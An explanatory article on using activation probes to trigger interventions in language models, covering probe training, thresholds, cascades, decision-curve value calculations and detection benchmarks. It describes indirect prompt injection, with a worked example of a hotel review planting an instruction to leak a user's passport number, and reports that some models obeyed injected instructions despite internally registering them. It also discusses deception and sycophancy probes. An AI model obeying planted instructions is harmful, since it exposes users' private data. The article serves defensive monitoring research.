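# Using activation probes to decide when to intervene in a language model's output

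## How a probe reads a model and switches an intervention on

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and returns a score for some property, such as whether the conversation concerns a medical emergency or whether a web page the model has just opened contains hidden instructions. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying the layers of neural networks, and for years researchers used probes mainly for that purpose. A probe can also trigger an intervention. Software reads the score while the model is running and, if the score is high enough, inserts a warning, looks up documents, refuses the request or alters the model's computation. Otherwise, the model continues as usual.

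Most interventions have side effects, and a caution that fixes one answer in fifty may spoil some of the other forty-nine. A probe takes little compute and makes it possible to intervene only where there seems to be reason to. But even if a probe is almost always right about when a problem is present, the warning it triggers may change nothing or make a good answer worse.

### From text to activations

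A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revise it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as a running sum. Each layer adds to a token's vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately.

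h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. For a probe, an activation is the stream's value at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector h into next-token probabilities, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as softmax(W·LN(h)). LN rescales the vector, the matrix W has one row per vocabulary entry and gives each entry a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

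Attention lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. The stream also carries much more information than the model needs to predict the next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists some of what probes have recovered from it: the grammatical structure of sentences, whether a statement is true, and even the correct answer when the model went on to give an invented one.

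### Training the probe

The recipe is short. Collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run them through the model, and save the activation h at one chosen layer. Then fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number in the vector (together, w) and an offset b, and computes the score

s = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. Fitting leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to minimise a penalty of −log s on each positive example and −log(1 − s) on each negative one, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far an activation lies along it.

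The probe's score looks like a probability and may behave like one on data that resembles the training set, but on other data it often doesn't. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their scores were imperfectly calibrated, so they ranked cases by score instead of treating 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty.

Most of the work is in preparing the examples, because a probe will learn any difference that separates the two groups. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on 306 true statements, following an earlier design. Each statement appears twice as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction that describes the assistant as honest and once after one that describes it as deceptive, and is cut off five words before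 its end. The probe uses activations only from the statement, which is worded identically in both versions, because the instruction would have revealed the label. McKenzie and colleagues had the same problem with conversations in which a model's response could have serious real-world consequences. Their first synthetic examples relied on giveaway words, so they had GPT-4o invent situations before writing the queries, and used a simple word-count classifier to remove samples dominated by such words.

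Training a probe need not take many examples. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, built probes for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. With 256 training samples, their probe for one model reached an AUROC of 0.909 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all of kinds absent from training. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But with the smallest training sets, the score rose sharply on familiar data and lagged on unfamiliar data, which suggests that a probe trained on few examples can learn shortcuts specific to those examples.

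A simpler alternative, which needs no fitting, is to set w to the difference-of-means direction, the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues derived a direction from pairs as simple as a "yes" and a "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. That direction detected a planted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the planted behaviour stood out unusually clearly in the activations, so ordinary problems may well be harder to detect.

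The plain difference of means does not account for how much each coordinate varies within a class, so a noisy coordinate can outweigh an informative one. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each coordinate by its within-class variance. When Bajwa and Poesio compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B with data unlike the training set, logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes, and the difference of means was best at detecting sycophancy.

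### Choosing a layer and pooling over tokens

There is no theory for choosing which layer to read, so researchers train a probe at each one and keep the layer that does best in cross-validation, which tests probes on portions of the training data held back in turn. The best layer varies by property and model. Bajwa and Poesio settled on layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes, and suggest that properties which depend on combining more information become readable in later layers. For prompt injection, Dong and colleagues found the peak at layer 2 of 32 in one Qwen model and layer 18 of 64 in a larger one. They chose these layers by performance on the held-out test data, which slightly inflates the reported scores. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 without looking at the test sets.

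A text of 200 tokens yields 200 activations, and the gate needs one number. Three pooling rules are common:

- the last token's score, which relies on attention having gathered the relevant information there;
- the mean over all tokens, which suits evidence spread through the text;
- the maximum, which suits evidence confined to a few words.

A linear probe gives the same score whether one averages the activations and then computes w·h + b, or computes it for each token and then averages. The order does matter when one takes the maximum instead. Adding tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it, so long texts score higher than short ones simply because of their length. More elaborate probes learn the pooling. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the attention probe as softmax(Aq)ᵀAv, where A stacks the activations of all tokens, the learned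 vector q sets each token's weight, and a second learned vector, v, sets its score.

The best pooling rule depends on where in the text the property shows. McKenzie and colleagues got poor results from the last token, because the stakes of a conversation depend on the whole text. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies followed a template and differed only near the end, so the last token worked best. It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and found that the best averaged an AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. The advantage grew to between 0.04 and 0.11 on concepts of medium difficulty, but switching between two methods of constructing the direction changed the result by 0.15. Someone with a weak probe should probably look at how they built the direction before they adjust the pooling.

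### The gate and the actions it triggers

A hard gate acts if s ≥ τ and otherwise does nothing. Raising the threshold τ reduces false alarms but misses more cases, so the right setting depends on how common the problem is and how much harm each kind of error does. A soft gate instead scales the action, applying it at strength α·s, where α is the maximum strength. This suits actions that come in degrees, such as steering, but not all-or-nothing actions, such as refusing a request.

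Systems differ in how they use the probe's output. The monitoring system of McKenzie and colleagues accepts the probe's classification when the score is extremely high or low. It sends the cases with scores nearest the median, where the classification is least certain, for further checking. Dong and colleagues keep their intervention active for three more turns after the gate fires, in case the danger persists.

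The triggered action can take several forms:

- inserting text, such as a warning in the prompt or an opening passage in the model's reasoning;
- fetching documents, calling a tool or asking the user a question;
- refusing, or stopping an answer in progress;
- steering, which changes the activations themselves during generation, usually by adding a fixed vector;
- passing the case to a costlier check, such as a larger classifier or a human reviewer, an arrangement known as a cascade.

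A false alarm does less harm when it triggers an extra check, which adds some computation and delay, than when it triggers a refusal, which denies the user an answer. A probe too inaccurate to trigger refusals may therefore still work well as the first stage of a cascade.

### When the probe takes its reading

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, a step called prefill. If a probe reads the model at this point, the software can still add documents, insert a warning or decline to answer. But the answer doesn't exist yet, so the probe can classify the situation and at best predict the outcome. Dong and colleagues' labels reflect this by marking whether the latest tool result contains an attack, regardless of whether the model then obeys it.

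A probe that reads every token can catch an answer that turns bad halfway through. The software can then stop the answer or steer the rest of it, but the user will already have seen the earlier text unless the service delays displaying it. Reading every token also gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If a probe fired wrongly on one harmless token in a thousand, and the errors were independent, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would set it off about 39 per cent of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but smoothing the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens is usually still worthwhile.

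A probe that reads after the answer is finished can use the full text, and the software can then withhold the answer, ask for another or send it to review. However, the model has to generate the whole answer first. Agents can also take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, so the check has to happen after the model writes a command and before the software executes it. Waiting doesn't always give a clearer signal, either. In the two models where Dong and colleagues compared reading positions, the trace of an injected instruction was strongest around the start of the assistant's turn and weaker once the model had written its tool call.

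### Other ways to trigger the same action

A gate could use any of three other signals instead of a probe. These signals differ in how much compute and what access to the model they need.

| Trigger | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | One weighted sum per token it reads | The model's activations while it runs |
| Separate text classifier | A full pass of a second model over the text | The text |
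| Output probabilities | Almost none | The model's token probabilities, which not every service returns |
| Question to the model itself | Processing the question and producing an answer | The ordinary text interface |

The main advantage of a probe over a separate classifier is that it needs far less computation. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at six orders of magnitude, which matches a simple calculation. Their probed model has vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe needs roughly eight thousand multiplications per token, while a classifier with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers of intermediate size and worse than the largest. The saving assumes that the operator is already running the model and can access its activations. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, does not expose activations by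 default, but *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that can record or change them during generation, with what they describe as a small slowdown. If the model is closed, an operator can feed its transcripts through an open model and probe that instead. Dong and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and got results comparable to probing each original model, but this method requires the operator to run a second model.

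Output probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, and they contain more information than the model's chosen answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example. Let a hidden label Z be 0 or 1, and let a model score two possible answers as 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks the first answer, yet the second score determines Z exactly. The same paper points out that a model computes its output scores from its final internal state, so the scores may contain less information about Z than that state does, but never more. A low probability is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that several phrasings would do equally well.

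Asking the model is the easiest option, but the evidence on it is mixed. Martorell and Bianchi had eight models rate their own states, such as happiness or focus, during ten-turn conversations, and compared the ratings with probe scores. Asking for a rating shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to an ordinary next turn, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. The ratings mostly tracked probe scores taken after the question, and only weakly tracked those taken before it. Questions about the input worked better. Dong and colleagues gave models statements, such as that a tool's output contained a directive, and measured the probability that the model agreed. In seven of eight models, the best statement separated attacked from clean turns with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. These statements were picked after the fact from 96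 candidates, but the results are good enough that a well-chosen question is worth trying before a probe.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limitation to training the probe separately from the model, which leaves nothing to tie the probe's accuracy to the model's behaviour. He cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property from models' activations even though it could not help with the task the models had learned. A powerful enough probe may also memorise its training examples. The standard check is to retrain it on random labels. If it still scores well, the original result is more informative about the probe than about the model.

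Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. Amnesic probing removes the probe's direction w from the activation h, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the model's behavior changes. A change is evidence that the removed information mattered. If the behavior stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

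*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) helps explain why steering along a probe's direction so often has no effect on the output. Shafran and Geva measured which small changes to an activation affect the output in four models. They found the sensitivity concentrated in a few dozen directions out of several thousand, and the set varied with context. A probe can classify well even when its direction lies mostly outside that set. When they confined probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and detection fell by only 3 per cent.

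For many gates, the probe only has to correlate reliably with the property it detects. This is enough if the gate triggers a refusal or a call to a larger classifier, and Barez and colleagues make a similar argument for monitoring. If the software steers along the probe's own direction, that direction must also causally influence the model's output. A gate can even be more useful when the model fails to act on information in its activations, because an inserted warning would add little if the model already acted on it properly. Dong and colleagues found that some models followed an injected instruction even though their activations clearly marked it. Sometimes the models didn't mention the risk in their written reasoning, and sometimes they mentioned it and followed the instruction anyway.

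### One request through a gate

Suppose a travel assistant built on Qwen3.5-27B uses their defence, and a user asks it to find a well-reviewed hotel. As the model processes the request, the probe returns a low score, say 0.03, so the gate leaves the intervention off. The model then calls a tool that fetches reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction to send the user's passport number to an outside address.

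The conversation, including the reviews, goes back into the model for its next turn. At the end of prefill, before the first output token, the software takes the layer 18 activation (of 64 layers) at the position that opens the assistant's turn. It standardises each number using its average and spread in the training data, then computes w·h + b. Suppose the sum is 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the gate fires and the software writes a short passage about guarding against injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. The model continues from there and, if all goes well, reports on the hotels and leaves the passport number alone. The passage stays in effect for three more turns.

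On hard attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, this gate cut the success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6 per cent to zero. On tasks with no attack, the model succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time with the gate and 92.4 per cent without any defence. This difference, about eight runs in 291, is small enough to be chance. Inserting the same passage at every turn also cut the attack success rate to zero, but it lowered success on tasks with no attack to 82.4 per cent. On this model, the probe's only benefit over inserting the passage at every turn was avoiding unnecessary interventions on tasks with no attack.

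## When intervening selectively beats always or never intervening

Whether a gate like Dong and colleagues' is worth using depends on how common attacks are, how much damage each one does and how often the probe is wrong. Doctors face the same question when they decide which patients to send for a biopsy, and the calculation medical statisticians use for that decision applies here almost unchanged.

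### The value of a gate

Let π be the base rate, the share of inputs in which the problem is present. Suppose that acting on a problem case brings an average benefit B, that acting on a harmless case does average harm C, and that doing nothing counts as zero. If the software always acts, a share π of inputs gains B and the rest lose C:

value of always acting = π·B − (1−π)·C

A gate acts on only part of each group. Write TPR for the true-positive rate, the share of problem cases on which it fires, and FPR for the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Then

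value of a gate = π·TPR·B − (1−π)·FPR·C

Never intervening has a net value of 0, so a gate is worth running only if its net value is positive. To also beat always intervening, the harm the gate avoids by leaving harmless cases alone, (1−π)·(1−FPR)·C, must exceed the benefit it loses on the problem cases it misses, π·(1−TPR)·B.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single input. If the probability of a problem is p, acting is worth p·B − (1−p)·C, which is positive when

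p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a needed intervention is 20 times the harm of an unneeded one, the software should intervene whenever the probability that intervention is needed is above 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the medical example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10 per cent, and in effect treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

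In Dong and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.5-27B, inserting their protective passage at every turn prevented a successful attack in 34.6 per cent of attacked tasks but lowered the success rate on clean tasks by 10 percentage points. How common attacks must be for this to beat never inserting the passage depends on how harmful a successful attack is. If a successful attack is as bad as a failed task, always inserting the passage is better only when more than 22 per cent of tasks contain an attack. If an attack is 100 times worse, the threshold falls to 0.3 per cent.

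### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 contain the problem. A gate with a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent fires correctly on 900 requests and wrongly on 990. Its precision, the share of firings that are correct, is 900/1,890, or about 48 per cent. The table varies the base rate and the false-positive rate, with B = 20 and C = 1.

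| Base rate | False-positive rate | Correct firings | False alarms | Precision | Value per request, gate | Value per request, always acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 0.17 | −0.79 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% | 0.18 | −0.79 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 0.008 | −0.98 |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold nearly doubles the precision but adds only 0.01 to the value, because a false alarm does so little harm here. The rate matters more if the action is a refusal that hurts a harmless user as much as it helps in a problem case, so that B and C are both 20. At a 1 per cent base rate, the gate with a 1 per cent false-positive rate then loses 0.02 per request, and the gate with a 0.1 per cent rate gains 0.16.

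Even the gate with 8 per cent precision comes out slightly ahead in the table, because its precision is above the break-even point of 4.8 per cent. With B = 20, C = 1 and the same detection and false-alarm rates (90 and 1 per cent), the gate beats both alternatives at any base rate between about 0.06 and 33 per cent. Never intervening is better below that range, and always intervening is better above it. But precision is an average over all firings, so a gate whose precision is above break-even can still do more harm than good on the cases that barely reach its threshold.

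The rule also requires a real probability, which a probe's score often isn't. Researchers commonly train probes on about equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on such data and gives a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate in a service is 1 per cent, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this input are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. With B = 20 and C = 1, the score threshold should then be about 0.83, not 0.5. This correction assumes that problem cases and harmless cases otherwise look the same as in training, so choosing the threshold on data from the service itself is safer.

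### Why a good AUROC can go with poor precision

Most detection results come as an AUROC, which does not depend on how rare the problem is. Precision does. In terms of odds,

odds that a firing is correct = π/(1−π) × TPR/FPR

The base rate is the same for every detector, so it does not affect their ranking, but it does determine whether any of them is good enough. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that detect invented citations, the best independently developed tool has a precision of only about 16 per cent if 2 per cent of citations are invented, which is a realistic rate for a publication venue.

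Reasoning models often stop to check their work, and most of these checks change nothing. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a steering vector at paragraph breaks, which made checks rarer but lowered accuracy on harder problems. To protect the useful checks, Vitenko trained a probe to predict, at each break, whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. When the probe predicted such a check, the software left the steering off at that break and the next three.

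The probe had an AUROC of 0.84. But only 769 of 150,501 boundaries, about 0.5 per cent, came before a useful check, and the gate fired at 10 per cent of boundaries. Even if it had caught every useful check, no more than about 5 per cent of its firings could have been correct. It caught 36.6 per cent of them on held-out data. Vitenko did not measure precision directly, but these figures imply it was about 2 per cent.

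Vitenko then compared the gate with randomly leaving steering off at about the same share of boundaries. Accuracy was 86.75 per cent with the gate and 87.75 per cent with random skipping, a difference that could be due to chance. The gate saved 20.1 per cent of the tokens, while random skipping saved 29.5 per cent. The gate preserved twice as many useful checks per answer (0.48 against 0.24), but it also let through more redundant ones (7.6 against 2.9). The probe had found places where the model was likely to check its work, but most of that checking was unnecessary.

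AUROC also doesn't measure when a probe fires. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) studied answers that collapse into endless repetition. A rule that only checked whether an answer had hit the length limit scored an AUROC above 0.998 on all three models tested, although by then it was too late to intervene. The probe for Mistral-7B scored 0.99, but its first alarm came before the repetition began in only 26 per cent of the loops it caught, compared with 17 per cent for random alarms. On another model, Apertus-8B, the figures were 66 and 25 per cent, so a gate there would often have time to act. A late alarm may still count as a true positive, but it brings a smaller benefit B.

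### False alarms over a long answer

The false-positive rates so far have been per request, but a probe that reads every token makes many checks on each answer. If each of n checks has a false-positive rate of a, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 0.1 per cent, this gives the 39 per cent mentioned earlier for a 500-token answer and 98 per cent for a 4,000-token answer. Lowering the 39 per cent to 1 per cent would require a false-positive rate of about one token in 50,000.

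Clustering lowers these figures more when the errors are more strongly correlated. *ByteMark* (2026), on the related problem of detecting watermarked text, describes two extremes, in which tests that always fire together add no false alarms and independent tests increase false alarms by the full amount. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of tokens, always in runs of 25. An answer of 500 tokens still contains half a wrongly flagged token on average, but this now amounts to one run in every 50 answers, so only about 2 per cent of answers raise a false alarm.

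For a gate that reads every token and acts at the first alarm, the FPR in the formula should be the rate per answer, which can be measured without estimating the correlation. De Negri and colleagues ran each probe over complete healthy answers and chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5 per cent of them raised any alarm. On new answers from the same sources, between 4.5 and 5.6 per cent raised one. A gate that flagged tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000 to stay within the same limit.

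### Adding a second check

Let the probe in a cascade cost c per input and the second check cost k. The probe passes on a share f = π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR of inputs, so

cost per input = c + f·k

In the example with a 1 per cent base rate and 1 per cent false positives, f is 1.89 per cent. If the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade needs about a fiftieth of the compute required to run the second check on every request, which helps explain why some companies use cascades in deployed systems.

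The drawback is that cases the probe misses never reach the second check. Suppose that this check confirms 95 per cent of the real problems it receives and 5 per cent of the false alarms. Then 855 of the 900 correct firings remain, along with about 50 of the 990 false alarms, so precision rises from 48 to about 95 per cent. Anyone building the cascade has to measure those two rates on the cases that the probe passes on, because a larger classifier may well misclassify the same text as the probe.

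Whether the extra precision is worthwhile depends on C. With B = 20 and C = 1, the second check adds less than 0.001 per request, because losing 45 real cases almost cancels out the benefit of removing false alarms. With B and C both at 20, it turns a loss of 0.02 per request into a gain of 0.16. In both cases, the check's overhead, c + f·k, still has to be subtracted in the same units. Vickers and colleagues describe a similar deduction for medical tests that are invasive or expensive.

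### Measuring benefit and harm by rescued and broken cases

When the action is meant to improve answers, B and C can be measured by running the same inputs with and without it, as in an experiment with probes on chains of arithmetic, and counting the wrong answers it makes right (rescued) and the right answers it makes wrong (broken). *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) defines r as the share of failing runs that the action rescues and d as the share of successful runs that it breaks. If every success is worth the same, then B = r and C = d, and the rule is to act when the probability of failure exceeds d/(r+d).

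The paper tested this rule on AI agents, using a small language model that read the agent's text and predicted failure. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on simulated household tasks, intervening turned about 12 per cent of failing runs into successes and about 56 per cent of successful runs into failures. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so the rule predicted a small gain. In the full test, the best variant raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

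On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the same agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, and every variant made it worse. Another agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64 per cent to below 39 per cent with every variant. The failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, so poor detection is unlikely to explain these drops. *HalluPrism* (2026) explains that good models are easy to damage because the rescue rate applies only to the answers that were wrong, while the break rate applies to all those that were right. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, breaking an extra 1 per cent of its correct answers cancels out rescuing an extra 9 per cent of its wrong ones.

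The break-even point can differ widely between models even when the intervention is the same. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) cut off solutions to maths problems just after the first mistake, or after a correct step, and inserted a note giving the model's confidence as either 10 or 95 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the low figure led to 10.2 percentage points more correct answers after a mistake and 13.0 points fewer after a correct step. To break even, a gate that inserts this note therefore needs a precision of at least 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56 per cent. When the prompt also told the models to recheck their work if confidence fell below 50 per cent, the required precision ranged from 20.5 per cent for Phi-4 to 81.4 per cent for Mistral-7B. The Phi-4 figure is based on only 25 problems. Theron also inserted the note right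 after the first mistake, and a real gate that fires a few steps late would probably lead to fewer corrected answers.

Intervening selectively can raise the gain per intervention without raising the total gain. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), AI tutors watched a small model solve problems and could step in once per problem. They stepped in on 90 per cent of problems. Of their interventions, 25.5 per cent rescued an answer and 5.4 per cent broke one, a net gain of 0.20 per intervention. Tutors who knew in advance whether the answer would be right stepped in on 54 per cent of problems. Only 1.2 per cent of their interventions broke an answer, and their net gain was 0.30 per intervention. But multiplying by how often each group stepped in gives a net gain per problem of roughly 0.16 for the tutors who knew the outcome and 0.18 for those who didn't.

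### Predicting whether the action would help

The formulas use one average benefit for all problem cases, but some problems can't be fixed and others would have resolved themselves. The value of a gate is the share of inputs on which it fires times the average effect of the action on those inputs. Even a gate that detects problems perfectly is worth nothing if the action can't fix them. Ideally, the probe would therefore predict how much the action would change the expected outcome, rather than whether a problem is present.

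In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs on simulated household tasks to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent and quitting was best in 48 per cent. The two kinds of case were mixed together all along the scale, so no threshold on the risk score could separate them. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions, because the scores stayed in the same order.

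They then trained two predictors with the same inputs and method, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. Average regret, the gap between the best available option and the chosen one, fell from 0.51 with the first to 0.09 with the second. In a second set of tests, mostly in the middle of runs, acting on predicted failure gave a regret of 0.286, slightly worse than handing over every time (0.263), while a controller trained on the outcomes of the different options had a regret of 0.088. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over from the agent, the outcome-trained controller handed over less often than one triggered by predicted failure (35 against 48 per cent of tasks) and succeeded more often (45 against 37 per cent).

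These predictors use features of the run instead of activations, but one could label a probe's training examples the same way. But each example needs a run with the action and a run without it, from the same starting point, and many real tasks can't be replayed. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention (asking the same model to check its answer) was weak. For an action that works almost every time, such as refusing a harmful request, it is probably enough to train the probe to detect the problem.

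*Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that makes a small trial edit to the model's activations, measures how much the later layers change in response, and applies the full edit only if the response is strong enough. This directly tests how the model responds to an edit, but a strong response is only a proxy for a better answer, and the trial takes extra computation.

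### Controls for a fair test

A fair experiment compares the gate with never intervening, always intervening, and a random gate that fires equally often. The first comparison shows whether the system does any good, and the second shows whether being selective adds anything. The third is needed because a gate can look good merely by intervening less. On average, intervening at random on a share f of inputs has f times the value of always intervening. If the intervention does harm overall, a random gate that fires on 10 per cent of inputs does a tenth of the harm, so it beats always intervening without detecting anything.

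Vasudev and colleagues ran this control with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. The agent succeeded on 57 per cent of questions with no intervention, 51 per cent when the failure predictor triggered interventions and 49 per cent when they happened at random at the same rate. A two-point difference on 100 questions could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the predictor's timing was better than random. Forbidding interventions before the sixth step gave 53 per cent.

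A random gate used as a control should match the probe gate in more than how often it intervenes. Vitenko's random control skipped steering in blocks of four boundaries, as the probe gate did. Timing can matter as much. In matched runs, Vasudev and colleagues traced nearly all the broken cases to interventions in an agent's first two steps, so a random gate that intervenes early would make a probe that intervenes late look better than it is.

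On recorded data, the random gate's result can be calculated without running it, because a gate that fires at random on 10 per cent of inputs catches 10 per cent of the problem cases on average. In live use, each intervention changes what the model does next, so the random gate has to be run live too. *Precision on Demand* (2026) tests a gate that switches a small model to more precise arithmetic when the model is uncertain. The paper includes the calculated control but not a live one, so it doesn't show whether the gate beats random switching in live use.

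It also helps to include an oracle, a gate that intervenes only on cases known to fail otherwise. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the oracle raised success from 57 to 64.7 per cent. Running the agent twice and keeping the better answer, with perfect knowledge of which was better, would have given 68 per cent. Since even a perfect gate gained so little, improving the intervention would probably help more than improving the detector.

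## Tests of detection on recorded conversations and agent runs

Most of the evidence on probes comes from stored text. Researchers collect conversations or agent runs, label them, replay them through a model and compare the probe's scores with the labels. A high score doesn't trigger an intervention, so these tests estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates but not the benefit B or the harm C. Researchers can test several detectors on the same stored cases, but the results depend on who labelled the cases and which harmless ones were included alongside the harmful ones.

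### Conversations in which mistakes are costly

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations on about 8,000 synthetic examples, according to a summary of their study. They tested the probes on six existing datasets, which included requests for harmful help, tool use, medical transcripts and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. The researchers dropped test cases that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. These choices make the test easier than real traffic. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7 per cent of the time and with each other 77.6 per cent. No text was longer than about 4,000 tokens, and probes can fail on much longer ones.

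Of six probe designs, the three that use every token (mean, softmax and attention pooling) did best. They averaged an AUROC of about 0.91, similar to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The gap between probes and monitors was wider at a strict threshold. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, caught 55 per cent. If only 1 per cent of conversations were high-stakes, the probe's precision would be about 30 per cent and the monitor's about 36 per cent. Both are below the 50 per cent that a gate needs to break even, assuming a wrong refusal does as much harm as a correct one does good.

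Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, better than any of the monitors. The comparison is uneven, though, because McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the monitors on those examples.

They also tested their cascade, averaging the probe's and the monitor's scores on the cases the probe passed to the monitor. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, passing on 40 per cent of cases worked as well as running that monitor on all of them. Adding a monitor with one billion parameters improved on the probe's results, even though that monitor alone did worse than the probe, so the two probably make different mistakes. No combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

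Sending the cases nearest the median score for checking suits a balanced test set, where the median lies near the boundary between the classes. In a service where 1 per cent of conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation is harmless and the boundary lies near the 99th percentile, so an operator would have to send the highest-scoring conversations instead.

About 100 handwritten prompts revealed some odd failures. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the word "emergency" was removed, even though the researchers had filtered the training data for giveaway words. Jokes, ethical language ("responsible money laundering") or a harmless opening could lower the score of a dangerous request. One such opening was a request for a Barcelona itinerary, followed by a request for instructions on harassing people. In another example,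 the attention probe gave the word "jammer" a high score for stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it rated the whole text as low-stakes. These examples don't measure how often each kind of error occurs.

### Invented names, dates and citations

A long answer can contain dozens of correct facts and one invented court case, so a single label for the whole answer is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labelled individual names, dates, places and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as invented. Each token received the label of its item.

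An item is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. The training therefore came to reward the probe for scoring at least one token high in an invented item, and to require it to score every token low in a supported item. At test time, an item's score was the highest score among its tokens.

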